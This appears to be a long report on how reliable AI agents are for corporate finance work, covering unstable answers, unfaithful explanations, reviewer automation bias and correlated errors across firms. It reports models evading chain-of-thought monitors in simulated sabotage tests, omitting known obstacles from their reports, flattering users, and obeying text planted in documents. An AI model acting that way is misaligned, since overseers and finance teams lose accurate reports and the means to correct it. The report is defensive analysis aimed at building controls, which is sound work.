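The cause was mostly a setting that the agents did not adjust. Their median position was five times the money staked, in calm and turbulent markets alike, so a fall of about 20% would wipe out the stake. Asking the agents to calculate how far the price could fall before this happened didn't help. Agents that stated the figure took positions of the same size and lost their stake more often, in 5.8% of cases compared with 1.2%. Similarly, GPT-5.4 identified the danger of running out of cash at the simulated lender but did nothing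 about it. Barton and colleagues conclude that the software that places the order has to enforce the limit, so that the model can't ignore it. Most of these losses were virtual, but in an earlier trial with real money, only 16.2% of 3,505 accounts finished in profit after 21 days, with a fee of 2.3% on every trade.

Mistakes inside companies are harder to trace. Commonwealth Bank's misjudged job cuts became public because a union took the bank to a tribunal. If a poor forecast led a firm to borrow too much, the loss might appear years later and be blamed on bad luck or a weak economy.

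A lender with thousands of applications a year could test directly whether an AI system's analysis improves its decisions. It could give staff the analysis for a random half of the applications, have them decide every application, and compare the two halves' profit per application two years later. The comparison has to include rejected applicants, counted as zero profit, because default rates alone would favour a system that led staff to reject almost everyone.

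## Are the answers stable, and do the explanations show how they were reached?

The system would often analyse an application quite differently if staff submitted it again, although a trial like the lender's assumes that it would not. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* gives AI agents five attempts at each of its spreadsheet and document tasks. In early December 2026 the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 62.5% of the tasks right on all five attempts. The explanations that come with such answers vary at least as much, and they are weak evidence of how the model reached its conclusion.

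### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. It gives every possible next word a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of word i = e^(z_i / T) / (sum of e^(z_j / T) over all words j)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. Suppose the next word in a loan memo will be either "affordable", with a score of 2.0, or "risky", with a score of 1.5. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "affordable" 62% of the time, so two runs of the same request would differ 47% of the time. At 0.2, it writes "affordable" 92% of the time, and two runs would differ 14% of the time. At zero, it always picks the highest-scoring word.

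Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Providers' servers process many requests together, and rounding in the arithmetic can depend on how the server groups them. If two candidates for the next word are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), a study of how models handle made-up words, found that the output of models running on providers' servers still varied between runs at temperature zero.

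Irrelevant details in a question can also make answers less accurate. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), the 38 models solved 55.2% of the problems on a graduate economics exam when they weren't asked for an explanation. Adding an irrelevant detail to the problems cut that to 43.6%. Rewording alone may do less harm. On short survey questions in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), eight of nine models gave the same answer to every paraphrase, while people did so about 85% of the time.

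The order of the material can change the answer too, though the effect differs by model. Reversing the answer options on one survey question lowered the share of answers in one category by 10.6 percentage points for a Mistral model, 0.3 points for an OpenAI model and 4.4 points for people. An agent's search may return the pages of an annual report in a different order each time, so the answer can change even when the user repeats the same request.

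Model updates can also change the answers. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI's guide describes the model as briefer by default than its predecessors and advises developers to revisit instructions such as "be concise". A finance team that still uses that instruction from a wordier model could now get a memo without its caveats. Some products let customers stay on a fixed version of the model. Where that isn't possible, customers can rerun a set of past cases with known answers after every update.

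### How much they vary on financial work

Stability depends heavily on the type of task. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) covers 480 runs by five models on three kinds of regulated financial work, with 16 runs for each combination of model, task and temperature. Database queries stayed the same even at a temperature of 0.2, but answers drawn from documents drifted by 25% to 75%. At a temperature of zero, two small models gave fully consistent output, while GPT-OSS-120B, the largest, was consistent in 12.5% of runs (two of 16). Some of that drift may be harmless rewording. The study tested only five models, and they didn't all run on the same servers, so it doesn't prove that small models are steadier in general.

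AA-AnalystAgent uses more recent models and marks only whether the final answer is right. It has 80 tasks on real spreadsheets and documents, such as health spending reports and financial models, and the agent works with tools. These were the leaders at its launch, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026):

| Model, August 2026 | Average share of tasks right per attempt | Share of tasks right on all five attempts |
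|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64% | 41% |

The three models had similar average scores but differed in how consistently they solved the tasks. Gemini solved 41% of the tasks on every run, 40% on some runs and 19% on none. Average and repeatable performance also differed in the December results, where Inkling 2 Small had the best average per attempt, at 71.3%, but GPT-6.2 Astra took the top places for getting all five attempts right.

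Repeating a task is therefore a cheap way to find doubtful answers. Five attempts by GPT-5.5 cost about $5.75, which is trivial beside a $6 million loan. But agreement between runs doesn't prove that an answer is right. If Gemini gave the same wrong answer five times on every task that it never solved, five matching answers from it would be right only 68% of the time. On the economics exam, the irrelevant detail lowered the models' accuracy by more than 11 points, yet they changed their answers about as rarely as before, roughly 0.7 times per problem over five rounds.

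How a company uses the repeated runs also matters. Suppose the agent in the loan example finds the footnote about other debt in 70% of runs, and the runs fail independently. If the company runs it three times and takes the majority's figure, it will miss the debt about 22% of the time. If it instead checks every disagreement against the accounts, it will miss the debt only when all three runs do, about 3% of the time. But the runs may not fail independently. If the footnote is on a badly scanned page, every run may miss it.

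Average scores hide most of the instability in individual answers. In *QuantEval* (2026), three models answered the same financial questions three times at a temperature of 0.7, and their scores varied by less than half a percentage point between runs. Many individual answers could still have changed. If a test has 1,000 questions and a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 300 right on any run, about 150 answers will switch between right and wrong from one run to the next, while the total score will typically move by only about one percentage point.

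Models are inconsistent even on questions that most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer all the variants correctly on every repeated try. The weakest of the charted models fell to about 19% on this stricter measure.

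Models do worse on these questions than they would on a random set of easy ones, because each family of questions started from one that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. The questions are also not about finance, but 73% of the wrong answers came from those that required the model to see an image correctly, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. A company that gives its system scanned contracts or pictures of charts should expect more errors than one that supplies the underlying data.

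### The choice of model can change a valuation

Two models can each give stable answers and still disagree with each other. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) gave ChatGPT 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 only the names and tickers of 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. The models had to predict each company's share price and earnings per share at the end of 2024, six months after their training data ended, and write a short description of its business.

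ChatGPT's share price forecasts were on average 2.42 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, a difference equal to 12.5% of the average actual price of 19.28 yuan. Its earnings forecasts were also higher, and its descriptions were more positive. ChatGPT was less accurate, with price errors 12.3% larger than DeepSeek's. That gap implies that DeepSeek's price forecasts were off by about 8.8 yuan on average, nearly half the average share price, so neither model was a safe basis for a valuation. The published gap in earnings errors is much larger, at 67.8%, but it implies that DeepSeek's average error was more than four times average earnings. A few extreme forecasts may explain this gap.

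The researchers then changed what the models could see and how they asked.

| Condition | ChatGPT's price forecast minus DeepSeek's, yuan | Same for earnings per share, yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Name and ticker only | 2.42 | 0.40 |
| Request written in Mandarin | 1.52 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 nano, a newer model, instead of ChatGPT 4.1 | 1.66 | 0.18 |
| Both models can search the web | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Both models get summaries of Chinese news | −0.80 (not reliably different from zero) | 0.02 (not reliably different from zero) |

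The Chinese news summaries changed ChatGPT's forecasts but barely changed DeepSeek's, which suggests that DeepSeek already had this information. The average company in the sample had 27 articles in the Chinese media over the period and fewer than two in the American media. The two models' forecasts didn't differ reliably for 5,844 US companies, about which both had plenty to learn from. The bias can also work against DeepSeek, which did worse than ChatGPT in *ChatGPT and DeepSeek* (2025), a study of what models can predict from the *Wall Street Journal*.

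A fixed discount can't correct this error, because the forecast can be too high or too low. When a firm's bad news had appeared almost only in China, ChatGPT's forecast was about 3 yuan higher than DeepSeek's. When its good news had appeared almost only there, ChatGPT's forecast was about 0.7 yuan lower. A user who doesn't know what news the model lacks can't tell the direction of the error.

Cao and colleagues asked both models again a week later, and each model's new forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with its old ones. Share prices vary so much between companies that the correlation can be this high even if the forecast for a single company changes noticeably. With the published spread of forecasts, a correlation of exactly 0.95 would allow one company's forecast to move by about 5 yuan between the two requests. Averaging many runs would remove that noise but leave ChatGPT's optimism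 in place. The researchers had to average 50 answers per company from GPT-5 nano, because it doesn't let users set the temperature to zero.

Both main models are now old, and they had to answer from memory in the test. A CFO who attaches the documents removes much of the cause of disagreement between models, as the news summaries did. For a valuation, it is still worth asking a second model from a different developer, especially if the company is small or foreign and the press rarely covers it.

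### Readable explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is readable if a person can follow it and finds it sensible, and faithful if it describes what determined the answer. A memo can have either quality without the other. In the loan example, "cash flow in the bad scenario is 1.33 times the debt payments, so the loan meets the covenant" would faithfully describe the agent's calculation but be wrong because of the missed footnote. If the memo added that the firm's wide customer base supported the decision, that reason might sound sensible but have played no part in the decision.

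People can easily mistake a readable explanation for a correct one. In the economics exam, the researchers rated 86% of the models' explanations as coherent but only 58% as correctly reasoned, so more than a quarter were coherent but wrong. Writing out the steps may still be useful, since the models got 62.2% of the answers right when asked to explain, seven percentage points more than when they were not asked.

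Reasons also vary more between runs than facts do. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) reports a test in which a DeepSeek model answered the same 44 questions about one scientific paper eight times. Answers to questions about what the paper's authors had done scored 0.75 for similarity, where 1 means identical text, while answers to questions that called for explanation or judgement scored 0.59. Part of that gap is style, because different words can express the same reason. But a company that asks twice why the agent rejected a supplier may get two different reasons.

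A tester can check whether an explanation is faithful by changing a fact it relies on and seeing whether the recommendation changes. If the memo cites the firm's wide customer base as a reason, the tester edits the file so that one customer accounts for 60% of sales and runs the request again. If the recommendation stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the customer base. Because answers vary between runs, the tester needs perhaps ten runs of each version, and a shift from eight approvals to seven could easily be chance. The test can also make a faithful explanation look unfaithful when two reasons were each enough for the recommendation, because removing one changes nothing.

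Some studies described earlier come close to this test, and their results are discouraging. In live trading, agents that stated their risk took positions as large as those of agents that didn't. In the stress scenarios, GPT's stories hardly matched its figures.

OpenAI has tested a related question, whether software that reads a model's chain of thought can catch it misbehaving. GPT-6 Astra could evade this monitoring in simulated sabotage tasks, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). These tests mostly pushed the model to evade the monitor, which no finance team would do, and OpenAI found no sign that the model hid its reasoning in coded text. OpenAI still concluded that audits of a model's behaviour need methods that don't depend solely on the chain of thought. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better at evading such monitoring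 in some tests, according to the system card (the developer's safety report) quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Thezvi expects this kind of monitoring to lose its value where it matters most, but accepts that monitors can still catch some attempts when they see the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

A record of actions is therefore more useful in an audit trail than a record of reasons. An auditor can open the loan spreadsheet, recalculate the yearly payment and get the same 1.50 million as the agent. The auditor can also check which files the agent opened, which cells it changed and where each input came from. The auditor can't check a statement such as "we judged the risk acceptable" in the same way. Running the model again produces a new explanation, which may differ from the first even if the first was accurate.

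A useful log records the exact version of the model, its settings, the request, the documents in the order the agent read them, every tool call and the finished workbook. It should also include the model's written explanation, as a claim for a reviewer to check. When a decision must rest on stated reasons, as when a lender turns down an applicant, a company can put those reasons into a rule that a program applies, such as a minimum ratio of 1.25. The language model then only gathers the inputs, and the stated reason is the real one because the rule makes the decision.

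### Obstacles that the agent doesn't mention

An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the two new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, than GPT-6 Astra did. The system card describes them as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI is investigating the cause, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

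In the loan example, suppose the agent can't open the file with the recent monthly figures. It uses last year's average instead, and the memo gives a cash flow of 3 million without mentioning the substitution. If sales have been falling since the spring, the forecast is already out of date, and nothing in the memo would lead the CFO to ask. The substitution is harder to find than an arithmetic error because it leaves no wrong calculation in the spreadsheet. Something similar happened in the audit test, where agents lacked the evidence for a check and used whatever documents they had.

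OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Its guide for developers suggests telling the model to state its assumptions, to continue only if they are reasonable and reversible, and to stop and ask when something blocks it. These instructions still rely on the model to report on itself.

A program in the harness doesn't have that weakness. It can compare the documents that a loan review requires with the log of files the agent opened, and print the missing ones at the top of the memo. It can also block the memo until somebody has dealt with them. This works only for inputs that the company can list in advance. It wouldn't catch an agent that opened the annual report but skipped the page with the footnote, unless the log also recorded pages.

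### Agreement with what the user hopes

Models tend to favour answers that the user seems to want, which researchers call sycophancy. Training is one cause. In 2025 OpenAI gave more weight to users' one-click ratings of answers, which helped make its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, according to *Ο Sam Altman σπεύδει να διορθώσει την κατεύθυνση της OpenAI* (To Vima, 2025). Using these ratings also raised the number of daily ChatGPT users, so developers have a commercial reason to keep using them. OpenAI said in August 2025 that GPT-5 was substantially less sycophantic. How far this improvement extends to financial advice is unclear.

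A spreadsheet limits the problem but doesn't remove it. The yearly loan payment stays at 1.50 million however much the board wants to borrow, but the agent often chooses the assumptions. Suppose the request mentions that the board badly wants the loan, and the agent's bad scenario has cash flow falling to 2.5 million instead of 2 million. Even with the footnote debt included, the ratio is then exactly 1.25 and the loan passes. Every formula is correct, but the user's preference has changed one of the assumptions. Companies can prevent this by fixing the scenarios before anyone asks the agent for a recommendation.

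Companies can also measure how much a hint in the request changes a model's recommendation. An analyst sends the same documents with a neutral request, one that hints at a yes and one that hints at a no, and runs each several times. If the recommendation follows the hint, the company shouldn't rely on it. Models don't always give the answer someone wants. In the simulated call centre, GPT-6 Astra declined to promise the payroll cut that Finance wanted.

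### Misleading text in the documents

Many of the documents that a finance agent reads come from people with an interest in the result, such as borrowers, suppliers and companies for sale. They have always been able to flatter their figures, but a language model adds a new weakness because it receives its instructions and the documents as one stream of text and doesn't reliably keep them apart. Someone can therefore plant text in a document that acts on the model like an instruction, perhaps where a human reader wouldn't notice it. The model might then write a more favourable summary or omit a warning.

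Developers train models to resist manipulation, but resistance can drop from one version to the next. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were at first easier than GPT-6 Astra to talk out of their safety rules, and that OpenAI adjusted their limits in response. This is only indirect evidence about manipulation through planted text, because the attempts came from users. OpenAI added in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

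The safer approach is to limit what a deceived agent can do. An agent that reads outside documents doesn't need the power to make payments or change supplier records. A program can compare key figures with a source that the other party doesn't control, such as bank statements or a public register. It can also extract a document's plain text and flag any text that a person looking at the page wouldn't see. In the loan example, the lender would ask the firm's banks to confirm its other debts, so neither a planted sentence nor an overlooked footnote could hide the 0.5 million a year.

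## Can the people in charge catch the mistakes?

Restricting an agent's access limits the damage it can do, but somebody still has to decide whether its work is right. That person may accept the output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. In a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US bank professionals, 34% called automation bias the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework, the most common answer, according to American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*. In experiments, reviewers often miss errors, sometimes while feeling confident, and they do best when they can compare the output with something the AI system didn't produce.

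### The Nvidia experiment

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price one month ahead. Each saw a chart of the recent price and made a private forecast. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT alone, and everyone forecast again.

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the ChatGPT group raised its forecasts by an average of $5.11, while the discussion groups lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts proved less accurate than its first, while the discussion groups' second forecasts proved more accurate. People who had used ChatGPT also became more likely to give a forecast with decimals, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of overconfidence.

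The result on optimism is stronger than the result on accuracy. Random assignment makes it likely that the two kinds of advice caused the difference between the groups. But all the forecasts were about one price on one date, so the experiment tested accuracy only once. Since the ChatGPT group became less accurate after raising its forecasts, the price presumably ended below most of them. If Nvidia's shares had jumped that month, the same $5.11 increase might have made the group's forecasts more accurate.

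The chatbot also had no live market data, so it could do little more than extend the past trend. GPT-4o did the same with unnamed stocks, which suggests that the optimism wasn't specific to Nvidia. A current agent with access to news might give different advice. The researchers recommend consulting an AI system first and then debating its answer with colleagues, but no group in the experiment did both.

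### Finance professionals with AI advice

Evidence from professional analysts is mixed. In December 2023 the data company FactSet gave its subscribers an AI assistant at no extra cost. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) compared US analysts' reports that cited FactSet with reports that didn't, before and after the change. The FactSet reports came to use 26% more sources and appeared sooner after companies announced their earnings. But their earnings forecasts became 0.157 standard deviations less accurate relative to those in the other reports.

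The loss was concentrated among analysts who followed many companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. A statistical model that used the same information showed no loss, so the information had probably not become worse. The analysts seem to have had more material than they could weigh. But the researchers could see only whether a report cited FactSet, not whether the analyst had used the assistant.

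Kimbrough, Subasi and Yang found the opposite in *AI-powered Analysts*. Analysts at brokerages that used more AI forecast earnings more accurately, partly because AI reduced the effects of fatigue and optimism. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* found that moderate use improved analysts' forecasts and heavy use weakened the gain, which may reconcile the conflicting results. These studies compare analysts who chose their tools or employers, so other differences between them may explain part of the results.

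*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors approved or denied simplified versions of real loan applications. Some worked without AI, some saw an AI model's risk score, and others saw only whether the score was above or below a threshold. With the best threshold, 50%, participants were 6 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 4 points more accurate than those who saw the full score. They also decided about 7% faster than the full-score group.

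Even so, the specialists would have done about 6 points better by following the score. They had no useful information beyond it, so their own judgement mostly added errors. A CFO may have such information, for example that a large customer is about to leave.

In another field experiment, human evaluators improved lending decisions even though the algorithm was already highly accurate. The gains came from a small number of cases in which they corrected the algorithm's mistakes, the researcher Tian Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026). Showing evaluators the main factors behind a recommendation helped them notice when those factors contradicted each other. They then rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Evaluators who disagreed with the algorithm too often made decisions worse. A language model's written reasons may help less, because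 they don't always describe how it reached its answer.

How people use the advice may matter as much as its quality. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot in which students and other adults in Berkeley forecast public events. The error in the table is the Brier score multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25.

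| Forecasters | Number | Average error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who worked through the question with AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| Four AI models on their own | – | 5.5 |

Overall, the people with AI had an average error of about 13.6, barely better than those without it and far worse than the models alone. The nine who checked an existing guess did worse than someone who always answered 50%. Ming sorted people into these groups afterwards, and the groups are tiny, so the table can't show that how people worked caused their results. It does suggest a danger for finance teams if a manager asks an AI system to confirm a plan and treats its agreement as a second opinion.

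Bad advice can be as persuasive as good advice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) let people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund cut that share by almost 30 points. Telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice didn't weaken its influence.

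### What a reviewer needs

To catch an error, a reviewer needs the skill to recognise it, the time to look, information from outside the AI system, and the power to refuse. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most evidence on these conditions comes from artificial checking tasks, so it is a better guide to how people fail than to how often they fail at work.

Even experts miss many errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites trials in which scientific reviewers read papers containing known major errors. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training helped only modestly. People wrote those papers, so a firm can't blame every missed error on automation bias.

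Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether their checks worked. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people supervising a programming agent whose work sometimes contained defects that caused no visible failure. Participants were often very confident even when they missed the defects. They ran generic checks instead of tests that could have exposed the particular fault. In finance, confirming that the balance sheet balances is a similarly generic check. It can't reveal a missing loan, but comparing the debts in the workbook with the notes to the accounts can.

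Reviewers also need an easy way to object. *Bias in the Loop* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI system had extracted from companies' emissions reports. When they had to type the correct value after flagging an error, they accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation. To make objecting easier, a company could let reviewers reject a figure with one click and have someone else correct it.

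In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave managers in finance and human resources 20 minutes to review up to five documents, such as budgets, that contained planted errors. They told some managers that an AI tool had drafted the documents, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and others that a human employee had. In a March draft of the study, managers in the AI tool group averaged an F1 score of only 0.48 out of 1.

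The label made no difference on average. But among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, those shown the "AI employee" label caught about 16% fewer errors than those shown the "AI tool" label. They were also more likely to ask for another review, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. Only about 23% of the managers surveyed worked at such companies, so this result rests on perhaps 60 people per label. Wiles advises naming one person who answers for each agent's mistakes, which takes little effort and so makes sense even if the effect turns out smaller.

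### The time that checking takes

Checking an AI system's work can use up the time the system saves. The FrontierFinance experts spent longer grading each task than GPT-5.4 spent doing it, but far less time than the task took by hand. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker the illustration of an agent preparing loan documents in three minutes and a person spending 11 hours verifying them.

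OpenAI announced in 2025 that AI models could complete the tasks in GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that GPT-5's speedup falls to between 1.12 and 1.39 times once an expert reviews every output and redoes the failures. Even if the model never made a mistake, review time would limit the speedup to 3.6 times. Newer models fail less often, but they can't exceed that limit unless reviewing also gets faster.

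Lijo also works out how long a reviewer should keep looking. Suppose a draft contains a serious error with probability q, and a reviewer takes κ minutes on average to find an error that is there. Fixing it takes R minutes, while an error that gets through costs c minutes of work later. After V minutes without finding anything, the chance that the draft had an error and the reviewer has missed it is q × e^(−V/κ). Another minute of checking pays as long as that chance is above

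κ / (c − R)

If κ is 5, R is 10 and the loss from a missed error (c) is 600 minutes, the limit is 5 / 590, or 0.85%. The reviewer should check each draft for about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts contain an error, and for about 4 minutes when 2% do. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A better AI model therefore saves checking time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until its error rate falls below 0.85%, when checking is no longer worthwhile. If the loss from a missed error is ten times larger, at 6,000 minutes, the reviewer should spend only about 12 more minutes on each draft when 10% contain an error.

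A reviewer who trusts the model too much, believing its error rate is 1% when it is really 10%, will check for less than a minute and let an error through in about 8.5% of drafts. This saves about 12 minutes per draft but adds about 46 minutes later. Lijo calculates that a company would need to check 352 similar drafts in a row and find no serious errors to justify skipping the check altogether.

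The model assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find the error. But in the loan example, a CFO who reads only the memo and the spreadsheet won't find the footnote, however long they look. Five minutes with the annual accounts would help more than an hour with those two documents.

### Ways to organise the checking

Companies can combine several kinds of control. The loan example shows how differently they treat the same error.

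| Control | What it does best | Would it catch the missing footnote? |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each output | Applies knowledge that the system lacks | Only if the person opens the accounts |
| A person checks a sample | Measures the error rate and shows when it changes | Only if this loan is in the sample |
| A second AI model checks the first | Reads everything again at low cost | Only if it searches the accounts itself and finds the footnote |
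| Ordinary software recalculates | Finds arithmetic errors and broken links | No, because the arithmetic is correct |
| The payment system enforces the exact approval | Stops changes after approval | No |

Having a person approve each output is the most common design and the one most exposed to automation bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise while the agent works. But showing people more of the agent's work doesn't necessarily help. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they read a detailed log of an agent's steps. A redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but accuracy didn't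 change meaningfully.

Checking a sample takes less work than checking everything but catches fewer errors. If 1% of 2,000 invoices are wrong, a random check of 200 will find about two of the 20 errors. If an update to the model raises the error rate to 5%, the same check will find about ten, which is a clear warning. A company can also send people the answers that the system rates as least certain, but this works only if those answers are more likely to be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

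A second AI model helps catch mistakes if it makes different ones from the first. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), forecasts became more accurate when three different models reviewed each other's work, but not when they were identical. Even different models share many errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was worth only about two independent votes. If each judge misses a given error 30% of the time, a company that treats the nine as independent would expect them all to miss it about twice in 100,000 cases, when the rate would be closer to the 9% expected from two independent judges.

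An AI checker can also rely too much on the work it reviews. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs against company filings. When the prompt put the drafting model's error rate at a tenth of its true level, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when the prompt gave the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The instructions for an AI checker should therefore say which figures to check, rather than let the model decide how much checking is worthwhile.

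Ordinary software can recheck calculations without lapses in attention, but it finds only the errors its rules cover. Panda's shorter set of fixed rules missed about half of the errors but raised no false alarms. Such a program is therefore a good first step, so that people can spend their time checking inputs and assumptions.

Planted errors can test all these controls, including the human ones. Leigh Coney, a consultant, suggested to American Banker that companies occasionally add errors to AI output, count how many of them reviewers find, and share the results anonymously. He also recommended rotating reviewers between teams. Planted errors also give reviewers something to find when a good system makes so few real errors that people stop looking.

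### Separation of duties

Companies have long split the work of handling payments among several people, so that nobody can request, approve and make a payment alone. Accountants call this separation of duties. It helps guard against both fraud and honest mistakes, because a false or incorrect invoice has to get past someone who didn't create it.

An agent with too many permissions removes that protection. For example, a thief posing as a supplier might email a new bank account number. An agent that can edit supplier records, approve invoices and release payments might then change the account, approve a genuine invoice for $48,000 and send the thief the money. Every step would look routine, and no second person would have seen the new account number. PYMNTS considers such broad permissions a bigger risk in finance agents than invented numbers.

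Adding a second agent doesn't restore the separation if both read the same email and use the same supplier records. Irina Berkon of Metallicus similarly told CFO Upside that several agents may not provide independent oversight if they share permissions or weaknesses. Dean Quiambao, a partner at the accounting firm Armanino, would also separate the employees who set up an agent from those who approve the resulting accounts. Otherwise one person could change what the agent does and then approve the result.

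In a safer process, the agent only prepares the payment request. The approver sees the amount, recipient and account number on a screen the agent can't alter, and the payment system stores the approval. Before releasing the money, the system compares the payment with the approval and blocks the payment if anything differs. Each approval should also work only once, so that the agent can't repeat a correct payment. No published trial seems to have measured how much loss this process prevents. The argument for it is that, after the approval, it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention or on the agent following instructions.

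The approver may still accept the false account number if it is already in the supplier records, and the system will then make sure the payment goes to that account. Somebody therefore has to call the supplier to confirm new account details, using a phone number the company already had.

Banks still leave some decisions to people. Accounting advisers told Lugo in July 2026 that banks used AI for routine work on loan files but didn't let it decide how much to set aside for bad loans (*Banks are using AI to review loans*, 2026). Jagdeep Sahota, a payments specialist quoted in Nacha's *How AI is Integrated into Modernized Payment Models* (2026), wouldn't yet let a model decide by itself to move money.

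### Reviewers who have never built a financial model

All the human controls depend on people who know what a good financial model looks like, and most of them learned that by building bad ones that a senior colleague corrected. If agents take over the junior work, fewer people will get that practice. Accounting Today's *The AI revolution in accounting is real* asks who will develop the judgement to sign an audit opinion if young accountants only supervise AI. Researchers haven't answered this yet, and MIT Sloan lists a generation of accountants who have never worked without AI as a subject for future study.

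The closest evidence comes from medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by the software vendor Evolution AI, describes clinicians whose tumour detection rate during colonoscopy fell by about 6 percentage points after several months of working with AI assistance. Those clinicians already had the skill before they used AI. The effect in finance could be larger, because junior analysts who use an agent from the start may never learn to do the analysis themselves, but nobody has measured this.

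In Choi and Xie's study, senior accountants stepped in when the AI system's confidence dropped, but juniors often failed to, according to Stanford GSB. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* found that AI made low-skilled analysts' forecasts significantly more accurate, but not those of high-skilled analysts. A manager who sees only the finished work will therefore find it harder to tell which juniors could spot an error by themselves.

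Small gaps in skill may also grow. *Delegation and Verification under AI* uses a mathematical model to show that workers who differ slightly in how well they can check AI output may behave very differently, even if none of them is biased. A worker who is slightly less productive at checking may sensibly stop doing it, and the lack of practice would then widen the gap.

A firm could preserve the skill by having juniors build some financial models by hand before they see the agent's version, then explain every difference between the two. In the loan example, a junior who had listed the borrower's debts from its accounts would calculate payments of 2.00 million a year, see the agent's figure of 1.50 million, and have to find out why they differ.

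## What happens when many firms rely on similar models?

Checking an AI system's work by hand can protect a firm from that system's mistakes, but not from the effects of other firms' systems making the same ones. Suppose each lender's AI system wrongly refuses 10% of sound borrowers. If the systems err independently, a sound firm that applies to five lenders will be refused by all five about once in 100,000 cases. If all five lenders use the same model, data and scenario, this will happen in one case in ten. Each lender's error rate is 10% either way, so no lender would notice the difference by testing its own system.

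Shared errors can also reinforce themselves. If many lenders run the same pessimistic scenario for builders and cut their loans in the same week, builders cancel projects, their suppliers lose sales, and the next accounts look worse to every lender. Most of the evidence on how AI agents would behave in such situations comes from simulations, and it is mixed.

### Why shared errors don't average out

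When firms make unrelated mistakes, some lean too high and others too low, and much of the effect on a market cancels out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this with a standard formula. If N models each have errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

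The first part shrinks as more models join in, but the second part stays however many there are.

The researchers asked seven language models how they would trade in 64 scenarios with different prices, trends and analysts' views. They then subtracted each model's usual response to the gap between price and true value, and compared what was left. The variance of this remainder was 0.021 for one model. Averaging across more models could not bring it below 0.010, whereas averaging across a hundred independent models would have brought it down to about 0.0002.

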